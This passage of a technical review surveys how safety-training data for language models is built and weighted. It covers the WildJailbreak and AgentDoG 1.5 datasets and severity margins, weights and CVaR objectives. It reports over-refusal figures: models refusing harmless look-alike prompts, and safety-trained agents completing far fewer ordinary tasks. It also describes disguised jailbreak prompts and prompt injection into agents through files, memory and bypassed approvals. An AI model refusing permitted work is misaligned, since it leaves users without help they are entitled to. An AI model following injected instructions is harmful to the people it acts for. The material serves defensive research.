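This "natural" share is still far higher than the share Chu and colleagues found in one of their two sources, an existing log of conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot. Automated screening flagged 930 of the log's 21,012 distinct prompts for human review, and only 48 of those were unsafe, about 0.2% of the log. Most of the other unsafe examples came from an online forum or from a model that rewrote safe prompts as unsafe ones.

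The ratio of safe to unsafe prompts matters because a classifier trained on equal numbers of each learns to treat unsafe prompts as being as common as safe ones. It tends to flag more prompts, which raises recall (the share of unsafe prompts it catches) and lowers precision (the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe). Developers often combine the two into a single score, F1, which is high only when both are high.

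F1 can favour the wrong guard for a severe hazard. Suppose a million messages include 100 requests for help with a weapon, and compare two invented guards:

| | Caught | Missed | Harmless messages blocked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% | 80% | 0.57 |
| Guard B | 95 | 5 | 400 | 19% | 95% | 0.32 |

Guard A has a much higher F1 score. Guard B blocks 300 more harmless messages but misses 15 fewer dangerous ones. Guard B is therefore the better choice if missing one dangerous message is more than 20 times as bad as blocking one harmless message, which is clearly the case when the message is about a biological weapon.

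Applying this reasoning to real results requires knowing how severe the missed cases are. Only Pham and colleagues graded harm, and they published only averages. The other five teams counted every item as safe or unsafe, so their results can't show whether the remaining failures are the most severe ones.

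## Machine-written hazard scenarios: WildJailbreak and AgentDoG 1.5

When chat logs and hired attackers supply too few examples of a hazard, a developer can have a language model write more. The developer specifies the hazard, so its share of the dataset no longer depends on how often people ask about it. Unless the model refuses, it can write 50 examples in minutes, even of a request so rare that a developer would have to search tens of millions of ordinary messages to find any.

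### How targeted generation works

Most pipelines follow roughly these steps:

1. Choose a taxonomy, which is a list of hazard categories with definitions.
2. Draw a category on purpose, at random or to fill a quota.
3. Have a model write a scenario in that category.
4. Produce a safe answer and, for a preference pair, an unsafe one.
5. Filter out duplicates, harmless prompts and scenarios that don't fit their category.
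6. Count what remains in each category, then trim or refill.

For the category of falsified safety records, a model might write a request to fill in a village hall's fire-extinguisher log with a year of checks that nobody carried out. The safe answer declines to invent the checks and offers a blank log, while the unsafe one supplies twelve dates and sets of initials. If the model instead wrote a question about how often to inspect an extinguisher, the filter would remove it from the harmful set. The developer could keep it as a harmless look-alike, a prompt that resembles a harmful one but has no harmful purpose.

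Some commercial developers also write safety prompts for each category and use them alongside questions from real users. Pipelines differ most in the third step. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a guard model for the gaming platform Roblox. Its developers gave a language model the platform's whole policy document, which defines every category, and asked for a wide variety of attacks. They argue that reusing prompts from collections such as Anthropic's would limit variety. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes having a model rewrite safe text to fit one named category but not a closely related one, which should make the two easier to tell apart.

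Drawing on a taxonomy doesn't guarantee balanced coverage. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts across ten categories. Fraud received 46 pairs (23%), self-harm received six (3%), and drug and chemical synthesis received 5%. Collections written by people are skewed in a similar way.

### WildJailbreak's categories

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a safety-training set of about 262,000 prompts with answers. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities generated it. It has 50,050 plainly worded harmful prompts and 50,050 plainly worded harmless ones that resemble them. The other 161,434 prompts are disguised versions of these, which models wrote using tricks the researchers had collected from real chat logs.

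WildJailbreak's researchers adapted an existing list of risks into 13 categories under four headings: malicious uses, harmful language, misinformation and privacy. They collected five examples for each category by hand and had GPT-4 write more. The dataset has 50,050 plain harmful prompts, exactly 13 times 3,850, so each category probably had an equal quota. That is far more than SORRY-Bench's ten per category, but only 65 hand-picked examples guided the writing of all 50,050.

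The published table of categories includes fraud, mental-health crises, hate speech, sexual content and copyright violations. It has no entry for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for cyberattacks. Some prompts about these hazards may appear under "violence and physical harm" or "assisting illegal activities", but the method doesn't ensure that they do. If the quotas were equal, there were as many prompts requesting film scripts and other copyrighted work as there were about all kinds of physical violence.

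The researchers removed prompts whose wording overlapped heavily with others, then used a classifier to remove harmless ones. They trained their own classifier because existing ones made systematic errors on this data. GPT-4 labelled the classifier's training prompts four times under different instructions, and the researchers kept a label only when all four agreed. They tested the classifier on 3,091 prompts that paid annotators had labelled.

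GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals and was instructed to warn the user and suggest something useful instead. Each prompt has only one answer, so WildJailbreak provides example responses for training and is not a preference dataset. This is an advantage for severe hazards because nobody has to produce and store working dangerous instructions as the rejected answer.

### What the look-alikes did for over-refusal

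GPT-4 wrote two kinds of plain, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Some use alarming words innocently, as in "How can I hack my way through a jungle?" Others raise a sensitive subject for a harmless reason, such as asking how to avoid buying stolen art.

To measure what each part of WildJailbreak contributed, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on different parts of it, together with 300,000 general examples from which they had removed all refusals. They took the plain harmful test prompts from HarmBench and the plain look-alikes from XSTest, both existing test sets, and the disguised prompts from WildJailbreak's own test set.

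| Safety data added | Plain harmful prompts answered | Plain look-alikes refused | Disguised harmful prompts answered | Disguised look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 8.4% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Earlier public safety data | 66.0% | 7.6% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 6.4% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
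| Plain harmful prompts only | 5.0% | 10.4% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Disguised harmful prompts only | 32.1% | 7.2% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data made the biggest difference for disguised prompts. A model trained only on harmful prompts refused 54.4% of the disguised look-alikes, probably because it had learned to treat elaborate wording as a sign of harm. Adding the look-alikes cut this to 1.6%, while the share of disguised harmful prompts that the model answered rose slightly, from 0.2% to 1.7%.

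The effect was weaker for plain prompts. Adding plain look-alikes to plain harmful prompts lowered over-refusal from 10.4% to 6.4%, a drop of about ten prompts in a test of 250. Even the model trained with no safety data refused 8.4%, so there was little over-refusal to remove.

The model in the second row was trained on the older preference datasets from Anthropic and the Peking University team, plus a collection of jailbreaks. It answered slightly more plain harmful prompts than a model trained without safety data. The researchers suspect that many "chosen" answers were merely better than a bad alternative, which makes them poor examples to imitate. Chehbouni and colleagues' audit of Anthropic's data supports that explanation.

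The results for disguised prompts probably look better than they would in practice, because the same pipeline wrote both the training and test prompts. Jailbreaks that people had written and shared online still succeeded against the fully trained model 14% of the time. Adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones helped a great deal, but up to 60,000 were needed to raise the average score for safe and helpful behaviour above 95%.

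These averages combine all hazards. They show that machine-written data can teach a model to refuse harmful requests in general, but not how well the data covers the rarest or most severe hazards.

### Three draws for each scenario in AgentDoG

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as email, a payment service or a computer's command line. One label per prompt is too coarse for agents, because the danger may come from a web page the agent reads rather than the user. *AgentDoG*, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published in January 2026, describes a guard model that judges an agent's trajectory, the full record of its messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned.

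For each trajectory, the pipeline that generates the training data independently samples a risk source (where the danger enters), a failure mode (what the agent does wrong) and a real-world harm (what damage follows). In one published case, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The agent finds three contacts with that name and pays the coworker without asking. The samples for such a trajectory could be a flaw in the agent's own reasoning, an unconfirmed action and financial harm. In a safe version, the agent would ask which Zhang Wei the user meant.

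The first version had 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms. *AgentDoG 1.5* (May 2026) has 15 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms. A planning model outlines the task, the tools and the point where the risk appears. The pipeline then writes a safe or unsafe version of the full trajectory. Automatic rules catch malformed tool calls, and a model checks that the events are plausible and match the three labels. In the first version, checks like these rejected almost half of the trajectories.

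### Balancing and selecting the trajectories

Deliberately sampling scenarios can still produce an uneven dataset, for instance because some kinds fail the checks more often. AgentDoG 1.5 warns that without balancing, frequent patterns would "dominate training" and weaken the guard's judgement of rare risks. Its remedy, soft balancing, discards some examples from the largest categories and keeps rare ones whenever the trajectory clearly supports their labels. The method tracks both single categories and combinations of the three labels, but doesn't force them to equal sizes.

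The team then selects about 1,000 examples from a much larger pool. The selection starts with a small set of target prompts, each with a correct verdict that identifies the risk and a wrong verdict that misses it. For each verdict, the team computes a gradient, which describes how training on that text would change the model's parameters. Every example in the pool then gets a score:

score = gradient of the example · guard direction

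guard direction = average over target prompts of w × (gradient of correct verdict − gradient of wrong verdict)

w = p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(wrong))

Here p is the probability the model currently gives a verdict, adjusted for length. The dot is the dot product, which is large when two gradients point the same way. Training on a high-scoring example should therefore make the model favour correct verdicts over wrong ones. The team keeps the examples with the highest scores.

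This rule could undo some of the balancing, because the weight w is larger for targets the model already handles well. If the model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 on a familiar risk, that target has a weight of 0.9. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 on an unfamiliar risk, the weight is 0.2. The team chose this weighting because distant targets may be noisy and hard to learn from. But a model is likely to be weakest on rare hazards, so those hazards would have the least influence on which examples are kept. A hazard with no target prompt would have no direct influence.

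A thousand examples also can't cover all 15 × 21 × 11 = 3,465 possible combinations. At least 70% must be missing, although many of those may make little sense. Covering each category on its own is more realistic, since evenly spread examples would give about 48 for each failure mode.

The table shows accuracy on ATBench, a test of 1,000 trajectories from the same research programme.

| Model | Safe or unsafe | Risk source | Failure mode | Real-world harm |
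|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.0, 4 billion parameters | 64.0% | 46.8% | 16.5% | 40.6% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 72.4% | 75.2% | 27.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.7% | 33.6% | 13.5% | 30.2% |

The small guard comes close to GPT-5.4 on the basic verdict and is much better at identifying the cause and the harm, which is unsurprising because its training included those labels. It still gets the failure mode wrong almost three-quarters of the time, so a developer who used it to count failure modes in new data would get an unreliable estimate of coverage.

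*AgentDoG 1.5* reports no separate results for low-frequency risks, the ones that soft balancing should protect. The taxonomy, the written reasoning in the training examples and the selection rule also changed between versions, so the overall gain doesn't show whether balancing helped.

### Training agents on the scenarios

The team used the same method to write a separate dataset for training agents to behave safely, initially with 32,787 pairs of safe and unsafe trajectories. AgentDoG 1.5 checked whether each safe trajectory handled the danger, and 28,705 passed. The pairs could serve as preference data, but the team trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to imitate only the safe trajectories, along with 50,000 ordinary examples of tool use.

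In the table, the harm score and refusal rate come from AgentHarm, which tests agents with harmful requests. The attack rate comes from AgentSecurityBench, and the last two columns show how many ordinary tasks the model completed in two other tests.

| Training | Harm score | Harmful requests refused | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
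| None | 57.5% | 28.4% | 90.4% | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary tool use | 45.6% | 27.8% | 85.2% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| Ordinary + unfiltered safety data | 31.9% | 62.5% | 34.7% | 38.5% | 6.1% |
| Ordinary + filtered safety data | 20.3% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 42.5% | 6.1% |
| Same, then reinforcement learning | 18.0% | 77.3% | 46.8% | 53.0% | 22.8% |

Filtering out about 12% of the safety data cut the harm score from 31.9% to 20.3%, with no loss on the ordinary tasks. But the filter and the data come from closely related pipelines, so a type of danger that AgentDoG 1.5 doesn't detect could pass through the filter uncorrected.

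The model's completion rate on ordinary AgentDyn tasks fell from 49.4% before training to 6.1% afterwards. Training on ordinary tool use alone had already halved the rate, so the safety data accounts for only part of the drop. The drop occurred despite 50,000 harmless examples, perhaps because these didn't resemble the dangerous scenarios.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, recovered some of the lost ability. However, it nearly doubled the rate of successful attacks, from 23.8% to 46.8%. The scoring rule may help explain this. For tasks in which an attacker has tampered with the agent's surroundings, the reward is:

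reward = 0.5 × U + 0.25 × S + 0.25 × U × S

U measures whether the agent completed the user's task, and S is AgentDoG 1.5's safety score. If both range from 0 to 1, an agent that completes the task unsafely earns 0.5, and one that stays safe but fails the task earns 0.25.

### When the generator refuses

Models with safety training often refuse to write harmful scenarios, and the service hosting them may also block the request. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, sought 200 prompts about self-harm, but the hosting service's content filter let only 14 through. It did not try to bypass the filter and instead used templates that combined lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts. Templates guarantee the number of prompts, but the sentences differ only in the words that fill the gaps.

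A pipeline that drops refused requests without reporting them can recreate the shortage it was meant to fix. Suppose a developer asks for 200 prompts in each of ten categories. The generator refuses 2% of the requests in nine categories but, as with *Baszta*, delivers only 14 prompts in the tenth, self-harm. The overall success rate is 89%, which looks acceptable, but self-harm makes up 0.8% of the dataset instead of 10%. Developers should therefore report refusals by category.

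Safe answers can be missing in the same way. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a model writes its own training answers. When this fails for a prompt, the pipeline treats the case as a coverage gap and repairs it instead of dropping it.

A more direct solution is to use a generator without safety training. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) used a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse, to write dialogues about cybersecurity and chemical harm. For each combination of 10 invented users and 200 scenarios, the researchers asked for 15 dialogues that a monitor should block and 15 that it should allow. They obtained 53,333 of a possible 60,000 dialogues. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then checked whether each dialogue matched its intended label.

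This is good evidence that the problem of refusal can be solved, even for technical hazards. It is weaker evidence that the scenarios are realistic, because a grader that checks for harmful intent may pass a scenario whose chemistry is nonsense. Developers outside the large companies may also have access only to "uncensored" open models, which may be less accurate about specialised hazards.

Some evidence suggests that uncensored models can at least imitate real harmful text. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), researchers had such models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the web forum 4chan. A moderation classifier still flagged 184 of the rewrites, and tests found no significant differences between these and the original posts. But each rewrite took its subject from a real post, so the result provides little evidence about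 scenarios that a model has to invent.

### Stock phrases and alarming words

A model that writes thousands of prompts tends to repeat itself. In WildJailbreak, the phrase "you are a" occurs 15,371 times in the 82,728 disguised harmful prompts, even after the researchers removed some of the prompts with stock openings. They acknowledge that the data may reflect the style of the models that wrote it and of the filters.

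Repeated phrasing does more damage when it appears mostly in the harmful prompts or mostly in the harmless ones. "How can I" occurs 7,466 times in WildJailbreak's plain harmless look-alikes. It isn't among the 25 most common three-word phrases in the plain harmful prompts, so it can occur there at most 415 times. A model could learn that a question beginning "How can I" is usually safe, whatever its subject. *The Safety Operator* has a similar weakness, since its harmful prompts are direct commands while its harmless ones often use an educational or narrative frame. *Shieldstral*'s method of rewriting safe text to make it unsafe should reduce the problem, because the two versions share a subject and much of their wording.

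Many safety datasets also contain prompts that make their harmful purpose too obvious. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful test prompts. Phrases such as "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft" recur throughout, although few people with a harmful aim would state it so openly.

The prompts are also highly repetitive. Golchin and Wetter scored how similar each prompt was to the others in its set, with 1 meaning practically identical. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts scored at least 0.95 against another prompt. With the threshold lowered to 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal number of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85.

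When Golchin and Wetter restated the requests without the alarming language, ten models that had refused most of the originals answered most of the new versions. They infer from this that safety training probably relies on the same overt cues. This is plausible but indirect, since they studied test sets and didn't inspect the models' training data. Their restatements also changed more than individual words, so alarming vocabulary may not explain the whole effect.

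In WildJailbreak's experiments, a model trained only on plain prompts answered 1.9% of plain harmful requests but 57.5% of disguised ones. A thousand bluntly worded prompts about a rare hazard may therefore provide much less coverage than one would expect from their number.

Look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, address the opposite error, over-refusal. The hardest look-alikes are ambiguous. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses one model to rewrite simple look-alikes so that either the intent or the action seems suspicious but the prompt is still harmless overall. A second model acts as a judge, and a third writes the answers.

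The closer a look-alike comes to real harm, the more its label needs checking, and models make mistakes here. For the Roblox guard, GPT-4o caught about 90% of the examples that human experts had labelled unsafe, and wrongly flagged about 9% of the safe ones. A disguised look-alike entered WildJailbreak's test set only if at least three people judged it harmless. For the first version of ATBench, which had 500 trajectories, four models from different families voted on each one. They disagreed on 227, and two experts independently reviewed each of those, with a third to settle disputes. Reviewers also checked a fifth of the cases where the models agreed, and found no errors. Concentrating on disputed cases saves reviewers time, but only a spot check could find an error that all four models share.

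### Hazards missing from the taxonomy

A generator that works from a list of hazard categories won't reliably write about hazards the list omits. WildJailbreak has no category for biological weapons, so generating more prompts with the same pipeline wouldn't close that gap.

Taxonomies also go out of date. AgentDoG's grew from 32 categories to 47 in about four months, largely because of two newer kinds of agent. OpenClaw keeps information between sessions and can act unattended, which creates risks such as contaminated memory and bypassed approvals. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, so an attacker can hide instructions in a software project. The update added categories and redefined old ones for these settings, but kept the same three questions about source, failure and harm. This is a sensible way to update a taxonomy without losing comparability, though it can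 only add a new risk after someone has noticed it.

Most taxonomies also name kinds of harm without grading their severity. AgentDoG's category for physical harm would include both a mild allergic reaction and a mass poisoning, and a generator given only the category may mostly write mild cases. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a taxonomy sorted by both domain and severity, but its developers then reduced every label to safe or unsafe. A simple improvement would be to sample a severity level along with the category, much as Ji, Hong and colleagues did for PKU-SafeRLHF, and to keep that level as a label on the prompt.

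## Giving severe harms more weight in training

When a dataset has only a few pairs about a severe hazard, a developer can give each of those pairs more weight in training. Ordinary preference training doesn't do this, because a pairwise label records which answer is better but not by how much.

### What a vote leaves out

The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* voted and also scored each answer from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria, with negative scores for clinically meaningful failures. A clinician who scores two answers +2 and −2 casts the same vote as one who scores them +1 and 0.

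In 19.8% of the votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion, so those votes must have been based on something else. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second. This comparison is rough because the models answered different mixes of cases.

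More votes of the same kind wouldn't necessarily show how much worse one response is than another. A reward model can learn that one gap is larger than another if annotators agree about it more often. But nearly everyone prefers a refusal to either an insult or working instructions for a nerve agent, so the rate of agreement hardly separates the two.

Developers can account for severity by adding a severity-based margin inside the loss for each preference pair, weighting each pair by severity, or using a training objective that concentrates on the worst outcomes.

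### A margin inside the loss

A margin makes training demand a larger gap between the two scores when the rejected answer is worse:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected − margin)

If the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 with no margin and 1.31 with a margin of 3. The margin also raises the pair's effect on the model, σ(margin − score gap), from 0.12 to 0.73.

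This effect can never exceed 1, and a pair with equal scores already has an effect of 0.5, so even a very large margin can at most double a severe pair's influence at the start of training. The margin's main effect comes later, when it keeps the model learning from the pair for longer. Once every gap has reached 4, an ordinary pair has an effect of 0.018, while a pair with a margin of 4 still has an effect of 0.5.

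The developers of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, had annotators describe preferences with phrases such as "significantly better" and turned these into margins, but didn't publish the data. In *LEGEND*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to produce margins without human labels. They had a model without safety training answer about 500 harmful questions, and paired each answer with a stock refusal. They used the average difference between the model's internal representations of refusals and harmful answers as a "safety direction". They then measured the distance along that direction between the two answers in each preference pair, sorted the pairs by distance into ten equal groups, and assigned the groups margins from 0.1 to 1.0.

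Adding these margins raised the accuracy of four reward models by an average of 2.05 percentage points on Anthropic's harmlessness data and 2.34 points on Safe-RLHF, a Peking University dataset. Feng and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of many candidate answers to each of 100 questions. Margins generally improved the choice when there were 128 or 256 candidates, but sometimes made it worse when there were 32 or 64, because the reward model picked harmless but irrelevant answers.

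The gains are real but provide little evidence about severe hazards. With ten equal groups, every pair in the top tenth gets a margin of 1.0. If one pair in a thousand concerns a catastrophic hazard, then for each such pair, about a hundred pairs about lesser hazards get the same margin. The safety direction also comes from comparing compliance with refusal, so it may measure how plainly an answer complies instead of how much damage it could do. Results also depend on the model used to measure the distances. With a larger Llama 2 model, the two smallest reward models were less accurate than with no margins.

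Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, apply a margin to rules instead of answers. Their reward model reads a written safety policy along with the conversation, so a developer can change the policy without retraining. To teach it degrees of severity, they follow these steps for each harm category:

1. A language model lists types of violation and repeatedly picks the most severe one left, which puts them in order.
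2. It writes a series of guidelines. The most lenient forbids only the worst type, and each stricter one forbids one more.
3. A classifier applies the guidelines to real conversations. The researchers keep a strict and a lenient guideline as a pair only if they are confident that the strict one catches at least 95% of what the lenient one catches.
4. The reward model learns to give the same answer a higher safety score under the lenient guideline than under the strict one, by at least a margin m.

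The published formula subtracts the two scores in the opposite order, apparently by mistake. The margin m is the same for every pair, so severity affects training through the order of the guidelines, not the size of the margin.

The reward model ordered 58.3% of severity-ranked test pairs correctly without either of the team's two kinds of added training data. Adding the strict and lenient guidelines raised this to 76.2%. The test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the higher accuracy shows that the model learned the intended order but doesn't show whether that order is right. The researchers checked 100 guideline pairs by hand and agreed with the order in 85.

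The safety benefit was less clear when Jiang and colleagues used the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model under several policies. They compared this with training on scores from an ordinary Llama model. With reinforcement learning, their reward model led to answers that were more helpful but less safe in all five settings they report. For a film production company, for example, helpfulness rose from 3.49 to 4.93 while safety fell from 0.87 to 0.81. A graded reward may allow a model to give slightly risky answers that are more useful, which would be a good trade if the remaining failures are mild, but the results don't show whether they are.

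DPO can use a margin as well. *Beyond Seeing* (2026), which concerns models that describe things that aren't in an image, grades each error from 0 to 3 and uses this loss:

loss = −log σ(β · (gap − λ · severity / 3))

Here the gap is how much further the model has shifted towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one. With the published settings, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the worst error adds only 0.05 inside σ. At equal scores, this raises the pair's effect from 0.500 to 0.512. A developer who copied these settings for dangerous requests would therefore put almost no extra weight on severe harms, even though the loss includes a severity term. SafeDPO adds a margin whenever exactly one of the two answers is unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this margin is a heuristic that doesn't follow from the method's objective. It also treats all unsafe answers alike.

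### A weight on each pair

A weight multiplies the whole loss for a pair:

total loss = Σ (weight × loss of the pair) / Σ weight

A weight, unlike a margin, has no upper limit, but published weights can still span a narrow range. *AgentHER* (2026), which reuses an agent's failed attempts as training data, sets weights between 0.3 and 1.0, so no pair counts more than about three times as much as another. That range suits its purpose of reducing the influence of borderline examples, but catastrophic harms would need a much wider one.

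Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, 10 of them about a severe hazard, and the developer gives each severe pair a weight of 100 and every other pair a weight of 1. The total weight is 9,990 + 10 × 100 = 10,990, so the severe pairs' share of the total weight rises from 0.1% to 9.1%.

The cost is that training now depends heavily on a few examples. The effective sample size measures this. It is the number of equally weighted pairs whose average loss would be as noisy as the weighted average, if the pairs are independent and equally variable:

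effective sample size = (Σ weight)² / Σ weight² = 10,990² / 109,990 ≈ 1,098

| Weight on each severe pair | Severe share of total weight | Share of one severe pair | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 9,264 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.91% | 1,098 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 40 |

A model can still learn about common harms from the ordinary pairs, but the overall training signal becomes about as noisy as if the developer had thrown away nine-tenths of the data.

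A weight of 100 has the same effect on the total loss as copying each severe pair 100 times. It adds no variety, so the model may memorise ten prompts without learning to recognise the hazard in other words. Reaching a 9.1% share without weighting would take about 1,000 distinct severe pairs.

Weights also make training uneven. About 6% of random batches of 64 pairs contain a severe pair, and in those batches a single severe pair usually has 61% of the weight. Drawing severe pairs more often, instead of multiplying their loss, spreads the same emphasis more evenly over training.

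### From average cost to the worst cases

Safe RLHF, the Peking University team's method for using its separate rankings, trains two scoring models. A reward model scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. The language model then has to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm:

maximise: average reward − β · (drift from the starting model)

subject to: average cost ≤ τ

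Here β sets how strongly the objective discourages drift, and τ is the highest average cost the developer accepts. Because the limit applies to an average, many very safe answers can make up for one terrible answer. Consider two invented models that each give 1,000 answers, with a limit of −10 (negative costs are safe):

| | Costs | Average cost | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 999 answers at −12, one at +1,000 | −10.99 | +8.24 |
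| Model B | All answers at −10.5 | −10.5 | −10.5 |

Both models meet the limit, and Model A has the better average despite its one disastrous answer.

The last column is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome among the worst fraction α of cases. When higher values are better, as with rewards, the definition is:

CVaR(α) = average of R over the cases where R ≤ q(α)

Here R is the reward, and a fraction α of cases have a reward at or below q(α). With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) train on CVaR directly in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. In each round, the language model answers a batch of prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and only the lowest-scoring answers update the language model. The method begins with full batches and gradually drops the better answers, because a model trained only on failures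 early on has few examples of good behaviour to learn from.

They tested this mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Ordinary training for average reward | CVaR training |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
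| Jigsaw comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

In a single run on the larger GPT-J, the score on film reviews also improved, from −1.51 to −1.11. The text became slightly less fluent. These are good results for the method, but the worst cases in these tests are hostile film reviews and rude comments, which are neither rare nor catastrophic.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of costs before and after training. Their target is first-order stochastic dominance: for any level of cost, the trained model should be no more likely than the starting model to exceed it. In symbols:

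Q_new(q) ≤ Q_start(q) for every q between 0 and 1

Q(q) is the cost that a share q of answers don't exceed, so Q(0.95) is the point where the worst 5% begins. Since it is hard to train on this condition directly, the researchers require a minimum total improvement instead:

∫ w(q) · max(Q_start(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

The function w(q) sets how much each part of the cost range counts. Weighting only the highest costs gives a conditional value at risk (CVaR) version.

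This substitute is weaker than dominance because the max discards every part of the range where the trained model has become worse. Suppose training turns a model whose answers all have a cost of 0 into Model A. With κ = 10, as in the experiments, Model A passes the equally weighted test with an improvement of 11.99. It also passes the version for the worst 5%, with 11.76, although its average cost in that 5% has risen from 0 to 8.24. Chittepu and colleagues prove that CVaR must improve by at least κ if the trained model is no worse anywhere in the part of the range that counts. They report that such worsening typically shrinks towards zero during training, but a one-in-a-million failure would be very hard to detect in the samples they use to estimate costs.

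They trained Qwen2.5-3B with reward and cost models built from BeaverTails. They used the cost model to count how many of the trained model's answers to test prompts were safe, and GPT-4o-mini to compare its answers to HarmBench's harmful requests with the Safe RLHF model's.

| Training | Safe answers, BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF, HarmBench | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
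| Example answers only | 55% | | | |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | | |
| Dominance, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Dominance, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Dominance, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

With equal weights, the method did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gain seems to come from emphasising high costs. The CVaR version's lead on HarmBench is within the variation between three training runs. Its worst answers had a lower cost than Safe RLHF's worst answers, but its average cost was higher, and its answers scored lower for helpfulness on the reward model. The same cost model was used to train the models and to score their BeaverTails answers, which probably makes all the trained models look safer than they are.

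Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, let the operator choose α after training. Their model takes α as an extra input, and a small set of added parameters adjusts its behaviour. For training, they write CVaR in an equivalent form:

CVaR(α) = max over η of [η − (1/α) · average of max(η − R, 0)]

The best η is the threshold where the worst fraction α of answers begins. A second network learns to predict this threshold for each prompt, so the method doesn't have to sort answers and discard most of them.

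They trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, with α set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and tested it at values in between. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, it scored 8.54 at α = 0.2, where higher scores are safer. A model trained only for α = 0.2 with the method of Chaudhary and colleagues scored 8.58, and one trained for α = 0.9 scored 5.57. One adjustable model can therefore nearly match several specialised ones. But even the lowest setting covers the worst tenth of answers, a far larger share than one-in-a-million disasters.

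Liu and colleagues envisage that users could choose their own level of risk. That is reasonable for film reviews, but someone seeking help with a weapon would choose the most permissive setting, so the developer would have to fix α for severe hazards.

All these objectives depend on their input scores. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on plain pairwise labels. If such a model gives similar scores to an insult and a set of weapon instructions, no rule for combining scores can separate the two.

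### Hazards that never appear in the data

Giving a category of harm more weight has no effect if the training data contains no examples of it. Objectives that focus on the worst cases have the same limitation, because a model can only learn directly from answers it produces during training.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, show that as a model improves during reinforcement learning, it produces bad answers less often and so gets fewer chances to unlearn those that remain. Focusing on the worst fraction α of answers doesn't fix this and wastes most of the samples. They add that DPO may not teach a model to avoid bad answers that are missing or underrepresented in the training dataset.

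The RePULSe method trains a second model to find answers that score badly but that the main model might still give, and then makes the main model less likely to give them. In a small test, the main model, DistilGPT2, completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens (words or parts of words). Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly reduced the probability of swear words but then barely reduced it further. RePULSe made that probability much lower, with nearly the same average reward. In tests on two larger models, with up to a billion parameters, RePULSe achieved a better balance between average reward and the rate of very bad answers.

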